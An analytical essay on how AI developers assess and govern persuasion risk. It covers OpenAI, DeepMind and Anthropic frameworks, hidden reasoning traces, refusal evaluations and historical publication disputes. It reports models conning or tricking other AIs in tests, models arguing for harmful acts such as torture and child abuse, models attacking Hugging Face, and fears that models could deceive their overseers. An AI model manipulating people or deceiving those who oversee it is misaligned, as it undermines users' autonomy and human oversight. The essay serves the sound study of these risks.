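In August 2024, GPT-4o became the first model that OpenAI rated above Low for persuasion. In OpenAI's tests, the model's articles on political topics were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the model just inside Medium for persuasion and Low for every other risk it assessed. Its rule still allowed release at that rating.

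### The deep research case

OpenAI's deep research tool searches the web for many minutes and then writes a long report with citations. The company's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the model behind the tool, and rates that model Medium for all four risks, including persuasion.

The main persuasion test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, such as that guests should take their shoes off by default, and invite others to talk them out of it. OpenAI collected posts along with persuasive replies by people, and had its models write replies to the same kind of post. Human evaluators read a post with one reply and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 of these ratings to calculate how likely a randomly chosen AI reply was to be more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. All the models it tested,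 including deep research, scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI said it had not seen models perform far better than people, which it defined as scoring above the 95th percentile.

The evaluators judged whether a reply seemed persuasive, and they could admire an argument without accepting it. The test therefore measures something different from the experiments that compared opinions before and after a conversation. A percentile also doesn't show how large the difference is. A model whose replies were all slightly better than every human reply would score 100, the same as a model that could persuade anybody. The human replies also came from forum users, who are probably easier to beat than professional canvassers.

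OpenAI also ran two tests in which the model had to trick another AI. In MakeMePay, deep research played a con artist, and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. Deep research got a payment in 36% of conversations. In MakeMeSay, it had to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword without arousing suspicion. It succeeded 24% of the time, less often than GPT-4o itself and much less often than o3-mini, a smaller model that succeeded 62% of the time. The model that wrote what OpenAI called "impressive structured arguments" was therefore rather poor at tricking GPT-4o. A developer can't assume that one test covers both rational persuasion and manipulation, though people may respond to either quite differently from GPT-4o.

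OpenAI explained the Medium rating by arguing that deep research was a bad tool for mass persuasion because it needed a lot of computation, answered slowly and had a limit on requests per customer. Somebody running a propaganda campaign would probably prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model.

This is a good argument about campaigns that need a fresh reply for each of a million people, but it doesn't apply to a single dangerous text, which the model has to write only once. If a report cost $10 to produce and 50 million people read it, the cost would be far less than a thousandth of a cent per reader. The argument also depends on prices and limits that a company can change at any time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*, OpenAI later offered the models through its API, which lets outside developers build a model into their own software. The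 system card doesn't mention the API in its discussion of persuasion, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI delayed API access because of the models' persuasiveness.

In response to the Medium rating, OpenAI increased its monitoring for influence operations and extremism, and trained its models to refuse some political persuasion tasks. It also said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. It reasoned that the danger in practice depends on how people personalise content, distribute it and present it over time, and that the influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. Later experiments only partly support this reasoning. Personalisation added very little to the effect of political arguments, and eight weeks of quiet repetition barely changed anyone's views. Neither experiment tested emotional dependence.

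### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Seven weeks later, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. In these areas, the company promises to test each major model and not to release a very capable one without sufficient safeguards. An ability gets this treatment only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. The table applies these criteria to the invented 3,000-word argument.

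| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | The invented argument |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify how the ability would lead to severe harm | Met, since a reader could be convinced and act |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Not met, since nobody can measure how many readers would turn violent |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful: 500 violent readers would have to kill or gravely injure four people each to reach 2,000 |
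| Net new | People couldn't cause the same harm with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, since people have always written dangerous arguments, though perhaps not this one |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can stop it | Doubtful, since beliefs change slowly but nobody has a refutation |

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criteria they fail. The invented argument clearly fails one criterion and might fail three more. It comes closest to meeting the last criterion if it is unsound but no specialist can find the flaw, because then nobody can correct it.

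The company also thought that many of the problems of AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on standards for labelling where content comes from and its support for state laws on it. In place of the old threshold, it relied on rules for how its models should behave, which forbid using them to manipulate political views; a ban on customers using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

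The old rule's threshold could stop a release before anybody read what the model wrote, while an investigation starts after someone has misused it. The current measures also apply mostly to politics and organised campaigns. A customer who asks for the best case against a moral restraint and posts it online under their own name isn't campaigning for a candidate or running a network of fake accounts.

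Critics thought OpenAI had underrated the danger. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change seemed a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether the company cared more about revenue than about its effect on society. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named told the magazine that the change was reasonable. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and much vaguer than helping somebody build a weapon, so a company can deal with it through its terms of service.

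The researcher is right about testing. ChangeMyView can't detect the rare reader who turns violent, and a threshold that nobody can apply gives false comfort. But OpenAI could have put persuasion on its new framework's list of "research categories", which are abilities that don't yet meet the five criteria but could contribute to severe harm. For these, OpenAI promises to study the danger and develop better tests. The list includes nuclear weapons even though, as the company explained, nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting, so difficulty in testing doesn't fully explain why persuasion was left off. OpenAI did say that it would continue to study how its models persuade people, but it made no commitment to develop a test that could affect a release.

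The framework also addresses the argument that somebody else will publish anyway. If a rival releases a model with a dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's. The announcement requirement is useful because it stops a company from privately citing its competitors to justify the change. But it applies only to the three abilities in the framework, so OpenAI doesn't have to announce it if it relaxes its treatment of persuasive models.

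### Harmful manipulation in European rules

In July 2025 the European Union published a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Its safety section requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks in every case: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

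The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. It lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods. Because it includes persuasion, this definition is broader than the academic one, which distinguishes manipulation from giving reasons. An honest argument could count as harmful manipulation if somebody used it strategically to distort what people believe. But it is hard to see how a sound argument distorts anyone's beliefs, so a company would still have to decide whether the argument was sound.

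OpenAI responded in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that explains how it meets its legal obligations in Europe and California. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI's published rules therefore covered harmful manipulation again, as a legal duty, but the company's own list of the most serious risks still left it out.

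OpenAI defines harmful manipulation more narrowly than the Code does. Its definition mentions distorting people's behaviour but not their beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. For hacking, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability, with examples of what a model in each tier can do. For harmful manipulation, it gives no tiers, only a paragraph in which it calls its approach "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. The Code asks developers to define measurable tiers for all four of its required risks, so this part of OpenAI's document seems to fall short.

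The lack of tiers matters because OpenAI promises in the same document not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. A reader can look up roughly what exceeding that level would involve for hacking, but OpenAI has published no such level for manipulation.

OpenAI's explanation is that monitoring after release handles many of these risks better than testing beforehand. This is convincing for influence operations, because a test can't show who will use a model or how, whereas investigators can notice 200 accounts asking for the same propaganda and close them. It is less convincing for an argument that can spread without further use of the model. Once a customer has copied the text, OpenAI can't monitor who reads it or take it back, even by closing the account.

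OpenAI's two documents also set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. An argument that moved 500 people to separate acts of violence might not meet this threshold either, because each attack would be a separate incident. The newer definition isn't limited to incidents of that size, but it was evidently written with one large attack in mind rather than many small ones.

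### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. A model reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it reported that the model hadn't reached this or any other critical level in the framework.

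The threshold is difficult to apply. Akbulut and colleagues found with Gemini 3 Pro that counting a model's manipulative cues is a poor guide to its influence. And a model that wrote the invented argument, with its reasons laid out for readers to check, might convince 30% of them without counting as manipulative.

Anthropic measured its models' persuasiveness early but didn't make release depend on the results. In April 2024 it published an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, its best model at the time, were about as persuasive as arguments by people. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but thought the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include among its commitments. OpenAI's decision to remove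 its persuasion threshold has been defended on similar grounds, though Anthropic had no such threshold to remove. Anthropic's later models were the most persuasive in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

All three companies think that persuasion could be dangerous and that nobody can yet measure the danger well. They disagree about what to do in the meantime because they disagree about which mistake is worse. A company that keeps a vague threshold may delay a harmless model, or may wrongly assume that a model below the threshold is safe. A company that waits for better tests may release a dangerous model because it never set a level at which it would stop.

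### Models withheld for other reasons

Developers will hold back a model when they can demonstrate the danger. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

The plan used for Mythos Preview would be hard to follow with a persuasive model. Testers can check whether a model has broken into a computer, since the attack either works or doesn't, and the selected organisations could use the delay to repair their software. Organisations with early access to a persuasive model could write rebuttals or warnings, but these are harder to deliver than a software patch.

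OpenAI's recent delays have similar causes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites an incident in which the company's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the extra safety monitoring added 20% to the computation needed during development. A company will evidently accept large costs and delays because of an ability that it has defined, tested for and promised to act on.

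In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it contains models during research, monitors them closely when employees start to use them, and protects against misuse once they are public. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model has to pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI has held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. The article doesn't list persuasion among the reasons. It also reports that employees can propose safety incidents for public disclosure and that the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. An employee who thought the public should hear about a dangerous argument might use this procedure, if the company agreed that an argument could be an incident.

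The employees who spoke to Mills about keeping the most advanced models internal were also worried mainly about control. Some of them thought the problem had no technical solution and wanted the companies to stop training new models. A researcher raised a fear closer to persuasion, predicting that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The people tricked would be the company's own staff, who might approve a model because it had misled them about its behaviour.

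### Has anyone withheld a model for being persuasive?

Since GPT-2, no developer seems to have publicly withheld a model mainly because it was persuasive. The closest case is probably Voice Engine, an OpenAI model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI showed it to the public in March 2024 but limited access because people might use it for impersonation, particularly in an election year. As with GPT-2, the company feared that people would be deceived about who was speaking, rather than persuaded by better arguments.

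A developer could conceal such a decision, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. A company could also delay a model for several reasons and announce only the one that is easiest to explain. Hacking ability is much easier to explain to customers and investors than a worry that the model might talk people into something.

This record is also weak evidence that developers considered persuasive models and judged them safe. OpenAI's rule against releasing a model that was too persuasive lasted from December 2023 to April 2025, and the company rated no model above Medium for persuasion in that time. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters came out more than a year after the rule ended.

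## What model reasoning do developers already keep from users?

Developers already withhold some of their released models' writing from users. The largest American companies hide their models' reasoning traces and train the models to refuse some requests for persuasive writing. Researchers who measure persuasion sometimes withhold their results too. A developer that wanted to withhold the 3,000-word argument might cite these practices as precedents, so it matters why people adopted them and whether they disclosed them.

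### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included several example reasoning traces, but customers would see only summaries written by a model.

OpenAI's main safety reason for hiding the model's reasoning traces was monitoring. The company could read a trace to see how the model had reached its answer, and might one day check it for signs that the model was manipulating the user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI couldn't train the trace to follow its content rules or to please customers, and it didn't want customers to see a trace without that training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI admitted that hiding the traces had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching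 the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

Monitoring is a reason to leave traces unedited, but a company could still show them to everyone with a warning. Hiding them helps monitoring only indirectly. If customers saw ugly or alarming traces and complained, the company would be tempted to train the model to write nicer ones, which would be less useful for monitoring.

Willison, who builds software with language models, was unhappy about OpenAI's decision to hide the traces. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on its reasoning work. OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave each reason, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have shown the traces if it had no competitors.

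### What customers see now

OpenAI still hides the raw reasoning traces of the models it runs for customers, including GPT-6.2, though customers can ask for a summary. It charges them for the hidden text and reports its length. A customer may therefore know that the model wrote 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering but be unable to read them.

Anthropic shows customers less of its models' reasoning than it used to. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, says that no setting returns the raw reasoning. A separate model writes the summaries, and with the newest models customers get a summary only if they ask for one. Anthropic's stated reason for giving summaries instead of raw reasoning is "preventing misuse", and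 its main reason for omitting summaries by default is speed.

Google replaced full reasoning traces with summaries in 2025, which annoyed developers who had used the traces to find faults in their software. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said very few people read the traces in the Gemini app, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google conceded that raw traces might eventually become "a critical requirement of all AI systems", as models do more of their work in them. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide to the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, offers only summaries and gives no reason.

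Some developers show the whole trace. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains how its V4 Pro model returns its chain of thought along with the answer, and an older DeepSeek guide told customers they could "view, display, and distill it". OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also have readable traces. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show these traces to the public, because they may contain harmful content or reveal private instructions.

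### Competition and safety

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Google also treats attempts to make Gemini print its full reasoning as a way of stealing the model's abilities.

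Anthropic has safety reasons for preventing this as well as commercial ones. Its *Preserved thinking* argues that training on Claude's reasoning could give a model new abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. It adds that traces can contain private information. These reasons may all be sincere, but a company that cared only about staying ahead of its rivals would also hide its traces.

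None of these companies says it hides traces because people might find them persuasive. OpenAI comes closest when it warns of harmful content in gpt-oss's traces, which would presumably include a call to violence, but it doesn't mention arguments. In its 2024 remark about manipulation, OpenAI was giving a reason to read traces itself, not a reason to hide them from customers.

Hiding reasoning traces is therefore a poor precedent for withholding the 3,000-word essay. Distillation takes a very large number of examples, so one essay would give a rival almost no help in building a model. Publishing it wouldn't make the model harder to monitor either.

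But a developer that hides traces can withhold an argument without anyone deciding to. Suppose the model in the invented case had worked out its argument in a trace while drafting a policy memo for a customer. The customer might have received only the memo and a two-line summary, and it's possible that nobody at the company would have read the full trace.

A hidden trace can also make it harder to judge an argument the model shows. Readers can examine an essay's premises without the trace, but if the trace contains a doubt about one of them that the essay omits, only the developer can discover the omission. Customers do know that the trace exists, which makes it a shallow secret in Scheppele's sense.

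### Testing whether models will try to persuade

Refusals are a different kind of withholding. FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval measures how common they are. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) prepared 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial opinions, conspiracy theories, demands that would weaken human control of AI, and statements encouraging plainly harmful acts such as mass murder. They instructed 12 models to persuade a user to accept each statement.

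GPT-4o played the user, whose agreement with the statement began at 20 or less out of 100. GPT-4o also judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. On a sample of replies, its judgment matched the majority view of three researchers 84% of the time, and 77% of the time for the plainly harmful statements. The sample left out outright refusals, which are easy to recognise, so the judge was probably more accurate on the full set.

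Kowal and colleagues didn't use human participants because it would be unethical to have a model encourage real people to commit crimes. The test only counts attempts, so it can't show whether the arguments were any good.

Every model argued for the harmless statements, but the models differed widely on the plainly harmful ones. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini almost always refused to persuade, as did Claude 4 Sonnet. After the researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards, it refused at most 3% of the time.

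The February 2026 update, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested newer models from the same three companies.

| Model | Results published | Attempts on plainly harmful statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 59% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2025 | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | About 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2026 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Near zero |
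| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning briefly | 2026 | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning at length | 2026 | About 25% |

When it reasoned only briefly, Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, including requests to encourage torture and human trafficking. With a less insistent prompt, it still tried to persuade the user in 75% of cases. More reasoning changed Gemini's behavior substantially but had no effect on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, which hardly ever complied at any setting.

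Google had also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate people than its earlier models, but saw no evidence that it was better at manipulating them. FAR.AI replied that Google's tests had too few data points to settle whether it was. In those tests, the odds that a person's belief would change had roughly doubled on average, but the margins of error were very wide.

All three companies have since released newer models, so these rates may be out of date. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, report that after they told Google about their results, the next version of Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics more than 50 percentage points less often. Gemini 3 Pro, released later, attempted it far more often again. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that a developer can train a model to refuse nearly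 all such requests, but Google's results show that the next version may not refuse them.

These refusals would probably not have stopped anyone from getting the invented argument. An argument against a moral restraint is more like the controversial opinions than the plainly harmful statements, which urge people to commit particular crimes. In 2025, only three of the 12 models refused to argue for any of the controversial opinions. Even GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or weaken human control.

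### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents about how their models should behave, and both allow one-sided persuasive writing. Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should normally describe the main positions on a disputed moral question without taking a side, though it should clearly say that slavery and genocide are wrong. If a user asks for one perspective, the model may present it, as long as it keeps to the facts and adds context where needed.

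The same version lets a model write persuasive political text for a general audience, but not text that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their views. In experiments, personalisation adds very little to a model's persuasive effect, so the text OpenAI permits may persuade people nearly as well as the text it forbids. The rule makes more sense as a ban on a disrespectful method than as a limit on persuasion. It would still allow a model to write an honest 3,000-word essay addressed to everybody.

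Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, states that Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay on request, because Claude and the user both understand that the essay needn't express Claude's view. Claude may add a note saying so. On questions where reasonable people disagree because of their values, Claude should by default be balanced and keep its opinions to itself. But it should be willing to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that the position's supporters would accept. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

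Anthropic's guidance also says that Claude needn't explain why it declines a request, but should admit that it is declining and shouldn't present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. A user who asks for the best case against a moral restraint should therefore get either a real attempt or an open refusal. The guidance includes a test similar to Kant's publicity test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

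Neither company tells its models to refuse an argument merely because it is convincing. Anthropic does address compelling arguments for crossing one of Claude's absolute limits, including arguments Claude comes up with itself. Claude may grant that such an argument is interesting and plausible, and still decline to act on it. Scott Alexander recommends much the same policy to people.

Developers' published rules don't guarantee that their models will follow them. Kowal and colleagues judged that many of the replies they collected clearly broke the policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

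Businesses that build on Claude also get some information when the automated filters that Anthropic runs alongside its newer models refuse a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories it reports: hacking, biological harm, help with building competing models, requests for the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for other harms. Anthropic has a category to protect its reasoning traces but none for persuasion, so a business would learn little about why a filter blocked its request for a persuasive text.

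### The Zurich experiment

Researchers have withheld evidence about AI persuasion for a reason unrelated to dangerous arguments. From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI used for its persuasion test. The accounts posed as ordinary users, and some claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a second model guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

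The forum's members hadn't agreed to take part, and its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The team told the moderators only after the experiment, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The moderators asked the university to prevent publication. The university initially answered that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the harm. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

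According to a draft summary already circulating by that time, the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. This was measured by the marks users award to comments that change their view. Outsiders can't properly check the figure without the full paper and its data. The results would also have been valuable because the experiment, unusually, tested people who didn't know they were in a study.

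The team withheld its paper because of how it had treated the participants, and publishing might have rewarded the team for that treatment. Nobody has a similar complaint against publishing the 3,000 words. In the invented case, the record of how the 200 employees reacted comes closest to raising one, and the developer could ask for their consent or publish only the totals.

Researchers who had their participants' consent have usually been much more open. After its 2024 persuasion experiment, Anthropic published the arguments that people and models had written, along with the participants' ratings. Some of the arguments came from models it had told to make up evidence. The topics were fairly tame, such as rules for online content and space exploration, so this shows little about what Anthropic would do with a dangerous argument. Costello and colleagues posted online the conversations from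 their first study of conspiracy theories, but in those the model argued against the theories.

FAR.AI had to decide whether to publish much nastier material. It released the test's statements and code, and printed several of the models' replies, including some from Gemini 3 Pro that argue for the sexual abuse of children. If it had published only the percentages, readers would have had to trust its account of what the models wrote. But anyone can now read those replies and reuse the test's prompts. Most readers would find these replies repulsive, so printing a few was probably much less risky than printing an argument that had convinced 30% of its readers.

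### Finding the argument elsewhere

When a model refuses a request, the user still knows what they asked for. They can try another company's model or an open-weight one, look for a book on the subject, or write the argument themselves. In early 2026, users could often get text from Gemini that Claude had refused to write. This makes a refusal easier to justify to honest users but less effective at stopping determined ones.

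The invented argument is harder to replace. People outside the company may not know to look for it, and there may be no equivalent elsewhere. If so, withholding it takes more from readers than a refusal does. It may also prevent more harm, because dangerous readers can't find the argument elsewhere either.

When a model refuses, nobody can read the argument it would have written, whereas the developer in the invented case has at least shown its text to ten specialists. A developer that trains a model to refuse a whole kind of request has to judge in advance that nothing the model might have written would be worth having. That judgement is reasonable for terrorist recruitment but much harder to defend for a disputed moral question, where the model might have found a sound argument that nobody had thought of.

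## What lies between publishing and secrecy, and who should choose?

The developer in the invented case has to decide what to do with the 3,000 words because its model did not refuse to write them. It has several options besides publishing or hiding them.

### Middle courses

The developer could announce the conclusion but withhold the argument. People would learn that a model had made a case against the restraint and that 60 of 200 employees found it convincing. They couldn't examine the reasons, so they would have to defer to the company's staff or ignore them. Some might drop the restraint because 60 strangers no longer believed in it, without seeing the argument's qualifications. Others would ask another model to write the argument for them. This approach suits a scientific warning better than a moral claim, because people can prepare for a danger without seeing all the evidence for it,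 but they can't judge a moral conclusion without its reasons.

Publishing the text with a rebuttal tells people everything. Rebuttals worked well against conspiracy theories, but the specialists haven't found a flaw in this text for a rebuttal to correct. A company that had promised never to publish without a rebuttal might attach a poor one, and readers who noticed its flaws would trust the original more. Some people will also copy the text without the rebuttal. If 50 million people read the text and a fifth of them see it alone, the invented rate of one in 100,000 gives 100 violent readers among those ten million, even if the rebuttal works on everyone who sees it.

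The developer could instead show the text to more outside specialists under a promise of confidentiality. The text would get more scrutiny, but the public would learn nothing unless the developer announced it. Suppose the text has a flaw, and each specialist independently has a 2% chance of finding it and a 1% chance of leaking the text.

| Specialists | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance that someone leaks the text |
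|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |

The middle column is probably too optimistic, because philosophers with similar training tend to miss the same mistakes. Confidential review can also fail if the company picks the reviewers and then ignores them. An agreement that let reviewers publish their verdict, but not the text they reviewed, would make them harder to ignore.

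If the developer delays publication until a fixed date, people eventually learn everything, and they can complain if the company misses the date. The danger remains unless somebody uses the time to prepare an answer. Delay helps most when the danger comes from the occasion, as in Mill's example of a mob outside a corn-dealer's house. A case for political violence is more dangerous in the week before a tense election than a year later. A company can undermine the delay by extending the deadline each time it approaches. If it keeps the deadline, it may have to publish a text that looks worse than when the company set the date.

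Lastly, the developer could lodge the text with an independent body, such as a university or a foundation. The public would know that someone who owned no shares in the company had a copy, and the company couldn't quietly delete it. The body could admit researchers to a reading room and publish the text once agreed conditions were met. It might also discover that three companies had lodged the same argument. No company would know this alone, and it matters a great deal for the unilateralist's curse. But a collection of dangerous texts would attract thieves, and if deposits were voluntary, the body would hold only what companies chose to send.

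### Why a summary can fail twice

A plain summary looks like the best compromise. It gives readers the premises and conclusion without the persuasive prose.

Publishing a one-page summary instead of the full argument works only if the danger was in the prose. In the experiments, models persuaded people mainly with checkable claims, so a faithful summary may keep most of the argument's power to persuade anyone who thinks it through. A reader can also restore the rhetoric by asking another model to expand the summary to 3,000 words.

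If the developer cuts more from the summary to make it safe, the summary starts to lose the argument's reasons. Suppose the argument depends on a carefully described case in which observing the restraint hurts someone. Without that case, the argument looks like a crude error, and readers wrongly conclude that the company was worried about nothing. Critics then refute the summary but not the original argument. A summary can even hide the mistake critics are looking for. If a word such as "harm" changes meaning between the original's premises, a summary that uses the word only once won't show the change.

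The developer could test a summary on 200 other employees. If it convinces 55 of them, it is about as persuasive as the full text. If it convinces five, either the full text had persuaded people through its rhetoric or the summary has left out the reasons. Someone who has read both versions would have to judge which.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 American officials tried to have a dangerous finding published without its details. Two laboratories had made the bird flu virus H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had paid for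 both studies, and its advisers on research that people might misuse, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), reviewed the papers.

According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the board's 22 voting members and two dozen others studied the data for five and a half weeks, exchanging hundreds of e-mails and spending more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the full methods and data. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that only selected scientists would get the rest.

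The board gave its reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Before this research, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so the result was a valuable warning of a possible pandemic. But the details would let other people build such a strain. The board also worried about an accidental release, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012).

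A panel convened by the World Health Organization disagreed in February 2012 and supported full publication, MDedge reports. The researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their results at that meeting, then revised both papers. The American board met again on 29 and 30 March, in closed session with a classified briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it recommended publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

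The majority gave several reasons:

- The revised papers didn't seem to let anyone do harm soon, because the mutations didn't appear to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.
- Knowing the mutations might help health officials to watch for dangerous strains in animals and to choose vaccines.
- Countries share information about flu with one another, and they might share less if the United States seemed to be holding back findings that could protect them.

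The six dissenters had read the same revised paper by Fouchier and thought it would let someone misuse the research almost immediately. The modified viruses seemed to them about as lethal as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because health officials couldn't yet detect a newly contagious strain in time and natural viruses might evolve differently from those in the laboratory.

Both groups saw a critical need for a secure way to share sensitive findings with the people who needed them. The November plan had depended on such a system, but nobody had built one. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers in May and June.

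By March the board had revised papers and new evidence, so its first advice wasn't necessarily wrong. But its change of mind suggests that reviewers should question an argument's author before they decide. A developer can question the model that wrote the 3,000 words but can't rely on its answers.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 the American government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together without access to secret documents. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to build a bomb sooner. He also saw no reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. In March he barred publication while the case continued. In September a newspaper in Madison,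 Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeal court ruled on the ban. *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

Both disputes concerned something close to a recipe, which made a compromise between publishing and secrecy easier to design. An editor can remove the methods from a flu paper and leave readers with a useful warning. Warren could likewise separate the design of the bomb from the debate about nuclear weapons. But in a moral argument, the reasons are the equivalent of the methods, and removing them leaves readers with nothing to debate.

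The flu experts also disagreed about facts that further experiments could settle, such as how lethal a virus was, whereas no experiment could settle a disagreement among ten specialists about a moral premise.

### Who might decide

The 3,000 words could go to the developer, a government, a review panel or a court for a decision.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Self-interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
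| Developer | Has the text, the model and the staff's reactions | Strong: sales, reputation and rivals | Weak if outsiders don't know that the text exists |
| Government | May know about threats, but has to get the text from the company | Strong if the argument criticises the state | Elections and courts, provided that its rules are public |
| Review panel | Can recruit the right specialists, but sees only what it receives | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Good if it publishes its votes and reasons |
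| Court | Hears both sides, though judges are seldom experts | Usually the least | Written reasons and appeals |

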